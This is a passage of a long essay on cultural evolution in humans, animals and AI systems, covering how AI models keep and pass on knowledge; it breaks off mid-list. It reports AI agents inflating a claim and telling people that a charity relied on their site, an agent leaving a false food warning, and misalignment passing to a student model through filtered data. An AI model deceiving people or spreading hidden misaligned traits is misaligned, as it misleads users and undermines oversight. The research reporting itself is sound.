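Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines. It lasted to the final generation in nine of them and died out in six. Nine in ten of the first learners chose to learn from a machine, because the machines had the highest scores, and by the last generation every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Depending on the generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people in these populations could explain in writing that accepting early losses leads to a higher score.

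All 15 populations had the strategy in the first generation after the machines, but only nine still had it three generations later. On average, about 84 per cent kept it from one generation to the next (0.84³ ≈ 0.6). If that rate continued, fewer than three of the 15 would still have it after ten generations. This is a rough calculation from a few small groups, but it fits Henrich's model, which suggests that a larger population would keep the strategy for longer.

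The researchers also had to design the task carefully to get this result. In pilot studies, people discovered simple strategies without help and could not learn strategies that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. A machine's discovery seems to enter human culture only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it once they see it, and can tell that it works better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reported an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which an algorithm's strategy improved people's scores only temporarily. People copied the algorithm less often than they copied other people whose solutions were about as good.

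The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) concludes that humans and machines have joined a single process of cultural evolution, in which each can build on the other's discoveries. That is true of Go, and it may become true of the new mathematics. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood the proof, so people can teach it and use its methods. It is less true of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Biologists use its predictions, but Brinkmann and colleagues observe that it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

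They also suggest that AI systems trained on one another's outputs might pass on strategies that people cannot follow, so that human and machine cultures separate. People might then keep using the results, as they use AlphaFold's, but depend on machines to produce new ones.

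## Whether culture or individual ability set humans apart

A serious rival to the cultural account holds that individual ability came first and made culture possible. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them patiently, but even Boyd and colleagues admit that nobody has managed to bring one up as a human. If chimpanzees lack the brains to learn what people know, that explains their lack of power at least as well as their lack of culture does. Developers can improve both an AI system's individual ability and its means of storing and sharing knowledge, so it matters how much each contributed to the human advantage.

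### The case for individual ability

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines brain implants that let chimpanzees transfer skills directly to one another. The chimpanzees could build on everything any of them had learned, but they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Science and writing cannot begin without general intelligence. On this view, communication and intelligence were both necessary, so they are not competing explanations.

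Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), explains why intelligence would have been useful long before people used algebra. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences over many generations. A human can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, while the animal or plant can respond only by evolving. Pinker calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

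His best example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They smoke it with material from old termite nests, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in the end of a long vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo at once. The hunters used both inherited knowledge and improvisation.

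Pinker takes culture into account, but he considers it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind. He thinks intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches a skill still has it afterwards, so people lose little by sharing knowledge.

### Copying without understanding

Pinker's account implies that some people in a community work out why a tool or practice works, and then share that understanding. Boyd and colleagues expect that people often follow a good practice without knowing why it works. In Fiji, for example, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins. They all observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

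Experiments with puzzle boxes also show people copying what they do not understand. An adult opens a box to get a reward, adding some visibly pointless steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Copying everything wastes effort on a simple box, but it is a good policy when following a cassava recipe, where nobody can see what the steps are for.

Another of their examples supports both sides. In 1824 a West Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, then fixed a half-submerged plate to the stern, modeled on a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies, hid them underwater out of embarrassment, and found that they kept a kayak steady enough to shoot from. Hunters improved the design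 over the next 50 years. The crucial step was an accident, but Reimer had identified the problem and deliberately tried two solutions, which is the kind of reasoning Pinker describes.

Boyd and colleagues have a stronger argument that intelligence alone does not explain human success. Chimpanzees can solve problems that monkeys cannot, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, but none of them has spread across the world as humans have. Neanderthals did not either, although Yudkowsky notes that their brains may have been larger than modern humans'. This suggests that extra intelligence brings limited power to a species that accumulates little knowledge, but it does not show how much extra intelligence would help a species that accumulates a lot.

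### How genes and culture drove each other

Yudkowsky treats the brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's total, as evidence that intelligence is valuable. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with 19 per cent instead of 20. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere in the body. But brains in the human lineage grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

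This argument shows that more thinking was beneficial, but not why. Henrich argues that there was more and more to learn from other people. Once human ancestors had useful skills to copy, individuals with larger brains could learn more of them and left more offspring. Their descendants could then maintain and extend a larger stock of skills, which made large brains even more useful. Biologists call this kind of feedback gene–culture coevolution. It would explain why a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become human, since its ancestors did not go through this process.

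In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modeled the feedback between brain size and knowledge. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, but it can hold more knowledge that helps an individual survive and reproduce. Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who have small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy others. Over many generations, brain size and the tendency to copy evolve while knowledge accumulates or disappears.

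A simpler mathematical version of the model predicts that a species will rely heavily on social learning only if copying is accurate compared with learning alone and learners can choose among others who know different amounts. Large brains are then an advantage only while there is enough knowledge to fill them. If copying became less accurate or knowledgeable individuals became harder to find, the species would evolve smaller brains.

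The feedback between brains and culture is hard to start, because a brain built for copying is of little use until there are skills worth copying, and few skills accumulate without such brains. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich speculates that living on the ground helped by freeing the hands for tools and exposing human ancestors to predators, which forced them into larger groups with more people to learn from. Lasting bonds between parents then gave children more relatives to feed and teach them. Individual ability is still essential at the start of this account, because someone had to be clever enough to invent the first things worth copying.

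Comparisons between species do not settle whether culture or individual ability came first. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* summarises studies in which primates with larger brains learned more from one another, lived longer, formed larger groups and innovated more. One analysis described in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* used data from 184 primate species. But Pinker's account predicts much the same pattern, because brain size is correlated with innovation as well as social learning.

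Pinker's proposed test has a similar weakness. He predicts that the human genome will show signs of natural selection on many genes that affect intelligence, language and social behaviour. One of his examples was FOXP2, a gene that impairs speech and grammar when damaged. But in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse set of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on it. Even if many other genes do show signs of selection, that would count only against the view that culture did everything, because gene–culture coevolution also predicts selection on genes that help people learn and speak.

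### Why the human leap was so abrupt

Gene–culture coevolution also bears on a dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about whether AI will improve smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's argument that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for such changes until their way of life shifted. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early and AI to become more useful fairly steadily.

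In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, yet brains that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting neighbours could also design nuclear power stations, which no ancestor had needed to do. He concluded that a small change in the design of a mind can produce a very wide range of skills at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

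Pope's reply to Soares also weakens this inference, since much of the leap came from accumulated culture and not from a sudden change in brains. But something had to make that accumulation possible, and Kulveit's suggestion that culture began a new evolutionary search is consistent with a small change having done so. Christiano argues that developers would find such a change early. This is plausible for abilities they can measure, but less convincing for an ability like accumulating culture, whose value might show only after many systems had used it for some time.

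### Toddlers and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether young children are generally more intelligent than apes or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding others' intentions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

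| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 74 |
| Chimpanzees | 68 | 36 |
| Orangutans | 59 | 33 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests but scored about twice as high on the social ones. The cultural account predicts this, since children that age have had no schooling and little time to learn from others. They seem to start with an advantage in social learning and to gain much of the rest of their advantage through it.

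The study has two limitations. Humans ran the tests, which probably made the social tasks easier for children than for apes. Children also later outperform apes in physical reasoning by a wide margin, and the study cannot show how much of that gain comes from teaching and how much from continued brain development.

The result also shows that the two accounts overlap, because learning from others is itself an individual ability. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that other animals have most of the relevant abilities to some degree, and that humans have them to a greater degree because reliance on culture selected for them more strongly.

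### Group size and contact

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea of the collective brain with a computer game. They divided 366 participants into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed everyone how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over 15 rounds, participants could practise either task and learn from others in their group. Larger groups were less likely to let a skill deteriorate, and more likely to improve on what they had seen and to keep both skills.

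However, more contact can make a group less inventive. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, participants combined ingredients to find a remedy for an imaginary virus. In some groups, everyone could learn from everyone else, and members soon copied the most successful person and gave up other approaches. In groups of the same size with only partial contact, members developed different approaches and later combined them, finding complex remedies that none of the fully connected groups found.

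These experiments show that population size and contact can affect technology when individual ability is about the same. They are weaker evidence about history, which involved harder skills and much more time than the experiments' 15 rounds. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania, a small sample, and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones.

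Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the historical claim in 2016. They argued that Henrich's model of Tasmania and similar models depend on learners copying the best practitioner, whereas children in foraging societies learn many skills mainly from their parents. They also pointed out that most comparisons of recent hunter-gatherers had found no link between population size and tool complexity. The environment explained the differences better, because people facing a high risk of food shortage tended to have more elaborate tools. They did not accept Tasmania as evidence for the population explanation either.

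Henrich and others replied that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, which may be very different in size from a local population. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because archaeologists can rarely measure who learned from whom. The experiments therefore support the mechanism better than the archaeology supports its importance in prehistory. The Polar Inuit remain a stronger case for the cultural account than the Tasmanians, because the Inuit clearly still had a use for the tools they lost.

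### What other animals can accumulate

Researchers long thought only humans could learn things from others that they could not have worked out alone. Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on this. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to reach sugar water. No bee solved it alone, even in colonies that had the box for 24 days. The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators by giving them an extra reward for the first step. Five of 15 bees paired with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without the extra reward.

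Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball inside and let the drawer close. None of them managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

In both experiments, humans supplied the innovation. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, made the same point about earlier research in which a trained bumblebee's method of pulling a string to reach food spread to most of its colony's foragers. Almost no bees discovered the method without help. If bees can pass on skills they cannot invent, invention may limit their culture more than copying does.

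Singh and colleagues argue that cumulative culture depends on other abilities besides social learning. People can give up a method that works for a better one, and they can plan far enough ahead to put up with a long apprenticeship. Learning to make stone adzes in one New Guinea village can take ten years or more, and Aché hunters in Paraguay do not shoot their best until about age 40. An animal that learned well from others but wanted an immediate reward would never acquire such skills.

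Pigeons can improve on routes they learn from other birds. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, researchers had pigeons fly home in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with one that did not know the route. Successive pairs flew more direct routes and eventually outperformed both single birds and pairs that stayed together, which stopped improving after about 13 flights. The researchers thought the birds were pooling information. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* later compared seven explanations and found that the simplest, in which the birds average their two routes, fitted the data best overall.

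Dalmaijer (2022), in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, showed that such improvement requires little intelligence. The simulated navigators knew roughly where home was, stayed near a companion, remembered landmarks imprecisely and avoided sharp turns. They could not judge whether one route was better than another. Pairs made 60 journeys, and after every 12 a newcomer replaced the more experienced member. Newcomers had no remembered route, so they were more likely to stray towards home than away from it, and they pulled their companions in that direction. Each newcomer then remembered the improved route and led the next newcomer along it.

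Route efficiency, measured on a scale where 1 is a straight line home, rose by about 0.09 per generation with the settings that gave the fastest improvement. Removing either the tendency to stay close or memory eliminated all or nearly all of the improvement. Navigators with no sense of direction flew much worse routes but improved nearly as much per generation.

This process has a clear limit, because no route can be shorter than a straight line. With the settings that gave the best final routes, pairs with newcomers reached an efficiency of 0.945, compared with 0.941 for pairs that stayed together and 0.931 for navigators travelling alone. Turnover made very little difference once each navigator was good at finding its way. The published version, *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024), dropped the words "cumulative culture" from the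 title.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman suggested in 2024 that other species also have culture that accumulates, but that human culture is distinctive in being open-ended. Leafcutter ants, for example, farm a fungus for food. A young queen takes a piece of it from her mother's nest to start her own, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become different from its wild relatives. But the ants cannot use what they have inherited to do something quite different. People can break a goal into smaller goals, arrange the steps in new ways and apply them to problems that did not exist before, with no obvious limit.

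If Morgan and Feldman are right, accumulation alone explains less of human dominance than the cultural account first suggested, because open-ended culture also depends on individuals' ability to represent long, unfamiliar plans. Culture may still have helped produce that ability, and it supplies most of the steps people combine in those plans.

### If ability and culture multiply each other

Taken together, this evidence counts against the simple version of either account. Chimpanzees in human homes have access to culture but cannot use much of it, while Franklin's crew had human brains but lacked the local culture. When two things are both necessary, it is often more accurate to multiply their effects than to add them:

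power = ability × culture

If ability and culture multiply each other's effects, asking what share of human power comes from each makes no more sense than asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. Suppose an AI population had three times the ability of people and ten times as much useful accumulated knowledge. Based on ability alone, we would expect it to be three times as powerful, or ten times based on culture alone, but multiplying them gives 30. These numbers have no real units, but they illustrate how either account alone could underestimate an AI population that was ahead in both.

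A model in which individual ability matters little could raise ability to a small power, such as 0.1. Since 3^0.1 is about 1.12, the same AI population would then be only about 11 times as powerful as people. Nearly all its advantage would come from having more members or from keeping and sharing knowledge better, and making each instance cleverer would add little.

The multiplication may understate the effect over time. A more able learner would probably lose less when copying and find more improvements. In Henrich's model, greater ability would therefore also make culture grow faster, so an early lead in ability could become a lead in culture as well.

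Against this, Vinding argued that the leap to cumulative culture can happen only once. Yudkowsky considers the same objection. Suppose a civilisation has 100 million members, and each can use a fraction c of what every other member works out. One simple formula for the knowledge each can draw on is:

knowledge = 1 + c × (100 million − 1)

In a population of 100 million where each member produces 1 unit of knowledge, members who share nothing have 1 unit each. If they can use 1 per cent of one another's work, each has about a million units. Perfect sharing raises that to 100 million, which is only a further hundredfold increase. A thousand AIs that shared perfectly would have 1,000 units each, far fewer than people who shared 1 per cent. If the AI population were as large as the human one and shared perfectly, each AI would have 100 times as much as those people.

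Yudkowsky therefore accepts that humans may have crossed a threshold, but doubts that they are already 99 per cent of the way across. He points to the printing press, which improved sharing long after people had speech and writing, yet seemed to bring larger gains than either. He doubts even more that humans have passed all such thresholds, since they still cannot rewrite their own mental machinery or expand onto new hardware. Vinding's argument is a reason to expect smaller gains from better sharing, but it cannot rule out large ones because nobody has measured how far across the threshold humans are.

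The order in which brains and tools changed would provide better evidence about prehistory. It would favour the view that ability came first if genetic changes affecting the brain came well before complex tools, and coevolution if tools and brains advanced by turns. The archaeological record is patchy, and researchers know the effects of few of the relevant genes, so the evidence may remain inconclusive for a long time.

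AI systems allow a more direct test, one that nobody could ethically run on children. Researchers could compare a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without notes that earlier models had built up on the same kind of problem. Suppose the weaker model solves 10 problems alone and 20 with the notes, and the stronger one solves 30 alone. If the effects of ability and culture add, the stronger model should solve 40 with the notes, and if they multiply, it should solve 60. If the notes mainly replace ability, it should solve only slightly more than 30. If ability matters little, the two models should score about the same whenever they have the same notes. The result would apply only to those models and problems.

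## How much AI systems keep and pass on of what they learn

Earlier AI systems can help later ones only if what they learned survives in a usable form. This knowledge can pass from one instance to another in four ways. Developers can copy a model's weights or merge the weights of several copies. They can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. An instance can leave notes for later ones to read, including skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. It can also leave tools and code for them to run.

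| Channel | What passes | What disappears | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or merged weights | Everything that training stored in the model | What instances learned on the job, which normally never enters the weights | Minutes to copy |
| Distillation | The teacher's behaviour on the examples it produced | Skills that the examples do not bring out | Days or weeks for a large model |
| Notes and skill files | Facts, advice and procedures that fit into words | Doubts, context and skills that are hard to describe | Seconds to write, but each instance has to read them again |
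| Tools and code | A working procedure | Often the reasons behind it | Usable as soon as someone saves them |

Any of these channels can store knowledge. For knowledge to accumulate, later systems also have to improve on what they receive.

### Generations against a single lifetime

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, proposed a strict test of accumulation. If each of G generations of agents learns for T steps, the last generation must outperform a single agent that has learned alone for all G × T steps. Otherwise, passing knowledge on has achieved no more than training one agent for longer would have.

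The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they learned by trial and error. In one task they guessed a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, they moved around a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of them, and had to visit a series of goals in the right order, which they had to discover. The third task was to find a short route through cities whose positions were partly or wholly hidden.

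Each new agent could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often. Over five attempts at a task, for example, its chance of seeing the older agent at any moment would fall from 100 per cent to 75, 50, 25 and finally 0. It therefore had to make its last attempt alone, and could then serve as an example for the next generation.

Cook and colleagues tested accumulation across generations of agents in two ways. In the first, the weights stayed fixed and each agent kept what it learned in working memory, so a generation lasted only a few attempts. In the second, each generation was a complete training run that started from random weights. They compare the first to accumulating knowledge and the second to accumulating skill.

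Both methods beat learning alone. When agents learned the digit sequence through their weights, they needed only one handover to outperform an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. The evidence from the route task is weaker for the working-memory version, because a lone agent trained on long episodes barely learned anything and the researchers could compare the generations only with a lone agent trained on short episodes.

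The lone agents settled too early on habits formed at the start of training. Resetting the last two layers of their networks helped, and combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. Even in the second version, agents did not inherit their predecessors' weights. Each learned by watching, so it could pick up good behaviour without the habits that had stopped its predecessor from improving, whereas an exact copy would have inherited both. This is a practical example of the problem in Henrich's model, where perfect copying leaves no room for improvement.

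Agents also had to learn how to learn from others, so for the working-memory version the researchers trained them beside a demonstrator that knew the answers but made mistakes. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate demonstrator relied on it too heavily and later accumulated less, while agents trained with a very erratic one never learned to use its example. These experiments show that accumulation is possible in simple worlds where a score identifies the best agent to copy. They are now mainly of historical interest because the systems that matter most in 2026 are language models.

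### Why copying weights does not pool experience

Copying an AI system's weights is the most faithful way to pass on what it has learned, and it is very fast. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 80 seconds.

Suppose a thousand instances of a model each spend a month working at a different company. Their weights normally don't change, so copying the weights afterward passes on nothing the instances learned at work. What they learned exists only in their transcripts, notes and code. A developer can give one instance's transcript to another, but all thousand transcripts would be far too much for one instance to read.

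If each instance did change its weights as it worked, someone would have to combine a thousand different files. Call the original weights θ₀ and the change made by the first instance Δ₁. The average of K instances is:

average weights = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) ÷ K

Averaging fully preserves a change that every instance made, but if only one of the thousand learned something, the average keeps a thousandth of its change, which will usually have little effect. Adding the changes together keeps each at full strength, but changes that work well separately can interfere with one another. Ordinary training mostly avoids these problems by averaging after every small step.

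Merging can still work well for a few models that started from the same original. Pathways AI says in an essay that averaging their weights often recovers a large fraction of the separate models' performance. It imagines AI companies giving each user an agent that learns, then repeatedly merging the agents and letting them diverge again. It expects this method to be useful within a single company, but thinks privacy and security concerns would prevent competing companies from merging their agents.

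### Continual learning in late 2026

Developers have to overcome catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model already knew, before a model can learn through its weights while in use. One user's work may also provide too few examples for trial-and-error training, and much of it has no clear measure of success. Pathways AI expects companies to solve these problems eventually, perhaps by updating an agent's weights every night. For now, it says, agents learn on the job through text files that software inserts into their working memory when the files seem relevant.

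Researchers increasingly call both methods continual learning. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test in which agents must pass one level before starting the next, applies the term to lasting changes to a model's weights, to the notes and software around it, or to both. Learning through notes avoids damage to the weights but does not make the model itself more capable.

Notes can nevertheless improve results considerably. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights used an external memory to store lessons from later corrections and from feedback on whether they had succeeded. Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often with this memory as when it could only search a fixed collection of documents. Agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved too, and each model benefited from the other's notes. A company can therefore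 keep its notes when it switches to a newer model, whereas changes to weights are useless to a model with a different design.

Some evidence also supports storing lessons in the weights. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *CLaaS*, that stores an agent's past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, because a situation at work may never occur again. On their task, changing the weights led to less forgetting and helped more with later problems than keeping the lessons in working memory. They tested only one task, so it is unclear how widely this holds.

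Skill files can also cause a kind of forgetting. An agent that revises its instructions after fixing one type of bug may get worse at fixing another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) therefore measures how each revision affects other types of task, and argues that agents have to decide which tasks each skill is for. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) notes that agents improving their own instructions had shown large gains mostly on fixed sets of similar problems. Nobody had examined whether they kept learning as the problems changed, as they would need to in a job.

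The August 2026 survey *Continual Learning in Transition* describes methods for every stage of a model's life, including some that adjust its weights during use as it encounters new material. In late 2026, however, deployed agents still depend mainly on written memory.

### What distillation passes on

A distilled model can learn more from its teacher than the right answers. In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gave for images of handwritten digits, but left out every image of a 3. After they corrected its bias against choosing 3, the small network recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in a test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits, since a 2 or an 8 that looks a little like a 3 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 3.

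The student learns much less about anything the examples do not cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style well enough to impress human raters. But the training did little or nothing to close the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the examples barely covered.

A student model can also surpass its teacher if the developers select good material. In 2024, Microsoft trained a small model, Phi-4, on data that included more AI-written text than any other kind. Phi-4 scored 56 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 51 for its teacher, GPT-4o. Microsoft's researchers chose the source material carefully, had models revise their own drafts, and ran the AI-written code to test it. Distillation contributed to cumulative improvement here because people and tests filtered what the student received.

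Filtering training data cannot remove everything that one model passes on to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered an effect they called "subliminal learning". They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any lists that contained anything besides numbers, then trained another copy on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards.

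More worrying traits passed the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

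The effect usually failed when the teacher and student started from different weights, and a short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about Jd, where J describes how much each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, its weights change by s = cJᵀJd, where c is a positive number. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives:

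d · s = c|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This proof covers only one small step, and real training takes many, but it still explains how lists of numbers can carry a preference for owls between copies of one model. Developers therefore cannot show that distillation is safe just by reading the training data. They also need to know the teacher's traits and test the student's behavior.

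### When models train on their own outputs

Repeated training on unselected AI-written text can destroy knowledge. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in 2024 with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace them, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

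Rare cases disappear first because a limited sample often misses them, and the next generation cannot learn what the sample left out. A bell curve gives a simple version of the same effect. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the last one's curve and estimates its variance, a measure of spread, by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. On average, the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. With 100 samples per generation, the variance expected after 100 generations is:

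0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Almost two-thirds of the original variance has gone, although no generation made an obvious mistake.

Real data largely prevents this. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, performance declined much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers usually add AI-written text to their existing data instead of replacing it. They compared the two policies in a simple statistical model. If e is the error after one generation, then after n generations:

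error if new data replaces old = n × e

error if new data joins old ≤ e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if new data replaces the old, but at most 1.55 times as large if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many generations follow.

Keeping old data limits the damage from training on model outputs, but improvement requires someone to select among those outputs. Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a mathematical task and on summaries of news articles. Removing wrong answers, or choosing the best of several attempts, prevented the collapse that occurred when they used unfiltered outputs. Model collapse is therefore manageable in programming and mathematics, where outputs can be checked, but remains a serious problem where nobody can tell good outputs from bad.

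### What happens to notes

Notes preserve text exactly until somebody rewrites them. To study how models change a text, researchers use a psychology method that works like the game of telephone. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that when ChatGPT retold stories in a chain, it favoured much the same content as people do, including threats, negative events and details that fit gender stereotypes.

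Jérémy Perez, Maxime Derex and colleagues used longer chains in 2024 and tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were. Texts that began very differently often drifted towards similar levels on these measures. The drift was stronger when a model had open-ended instructions, such as to continue a story, than when it only had to rephrase the text. An agent that must preserve a record should therefore have narrow instructions and, preferably, access to the original.

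A long-running example is the AI Village, where 27 agents work for eight hours a day on shared goals with chat, email and their own computers. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions, and summarises the file when it gets too long. The agent often keeps a conclusion in the summary but drops the doubts and reasoning behind it, then treats the conclusion as settled in a later session.

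A conclusion can lose its caveats as it is repeatedly summarised, which makes it look more certain than it did originally. If each summary had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 successive summaries (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

The agents exaggerated one claim as they passed it on. They had built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent back a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded this as evidence that the site was useful and decided to mention it in all their messages. They eventually told people that the charity's teams used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Within a session, agents often catch such errors by checking their logs, but after several summaries they may see no reason to check.

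The agents also write far more than they read. They write guides for newcomers but don't show them to newcomers, and they list lessons that they later have to learn again. Much of the Village's written culture is therefore, at best, stored but not used. Because the Village's goals change every few weeks and it has no control group, it is better evidence of how memory fails than of how often it fails.

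*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is a more controlled experiment on writing that remains after its writers die. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid where food was usually scarce. Agents could reproduce, but died when they ran out of energy or after 100 time steps. They could also leave written artefacts, such as plans, rules and maps of food, for others to read, change or destroy. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

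In the main version, populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps, or almost 17 maximum lifetimes. Their artefacts drew on earlier ones, forming long lines of descent, and the longest line in a run averaged 175 artefacts. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal scheme for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Agents also left path markers that helped others find food.

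When agents could write artefacts but not read them, the lines of descent were short and the texts less complex. Yet these populations survived longest, averaging 2,251 steps. The researchers suggest this was because the agents had less to think about. This explanation fits another result, in which giving agents 20 steps of history instead of one reduced average survival to 755 steps. The agents ran on a fairly small, distilled model, and a stronger one might handle the extra reading better.

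*TerraLingua* therefore provides good evidence that texts can build on one another after their writers die, but not that the population became better at living in its world. Another AI model judged which artefacts descended from which and how novel they were. In the main version, it rated only about 0.4 per cent of them as having medium or high novelty. Some artefacts were also harmful to readers. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south to keep others away.

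Writing can persist among agents with no private memory. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared store of constantly decaying text, which was their only memory between turns. The agents cooperated to preserve texts, and the texts evolved. This shows that a kind of culture can arise in a very simple system, but a text can survive through repeated rewriting without being true or useful.

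### Tools that others can inherit

Code has an advantage over advice because an agent can run it and see whether it works. In SwarmWorld, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, 200 identical agents gathered materials, built devices and wrote programs to control them. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) explains that the simulated world determined whether a device worked, regardless of what the agents believed. No agent had an assigned role, but some came to specialise in exploring, building or maintenance.

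Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo* ("200 AIs placed in a virtual world"), a Vietnamese news report, describes four sets of rules:

- With full culture, agents shared a world and could talk, publish notes, teach, trade and edit one another's programs.
- Without communication, they could do none of the talking, publishing, teaching or trading, but could still inspect devices and copy their programs.
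- Without explicit culture, they could not copy programs or inherit skills either, and had no record of who had made what. They could notice only physical changes, such as a new machine.
- In independent search, 100 agents worked in 100 separate worlds, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

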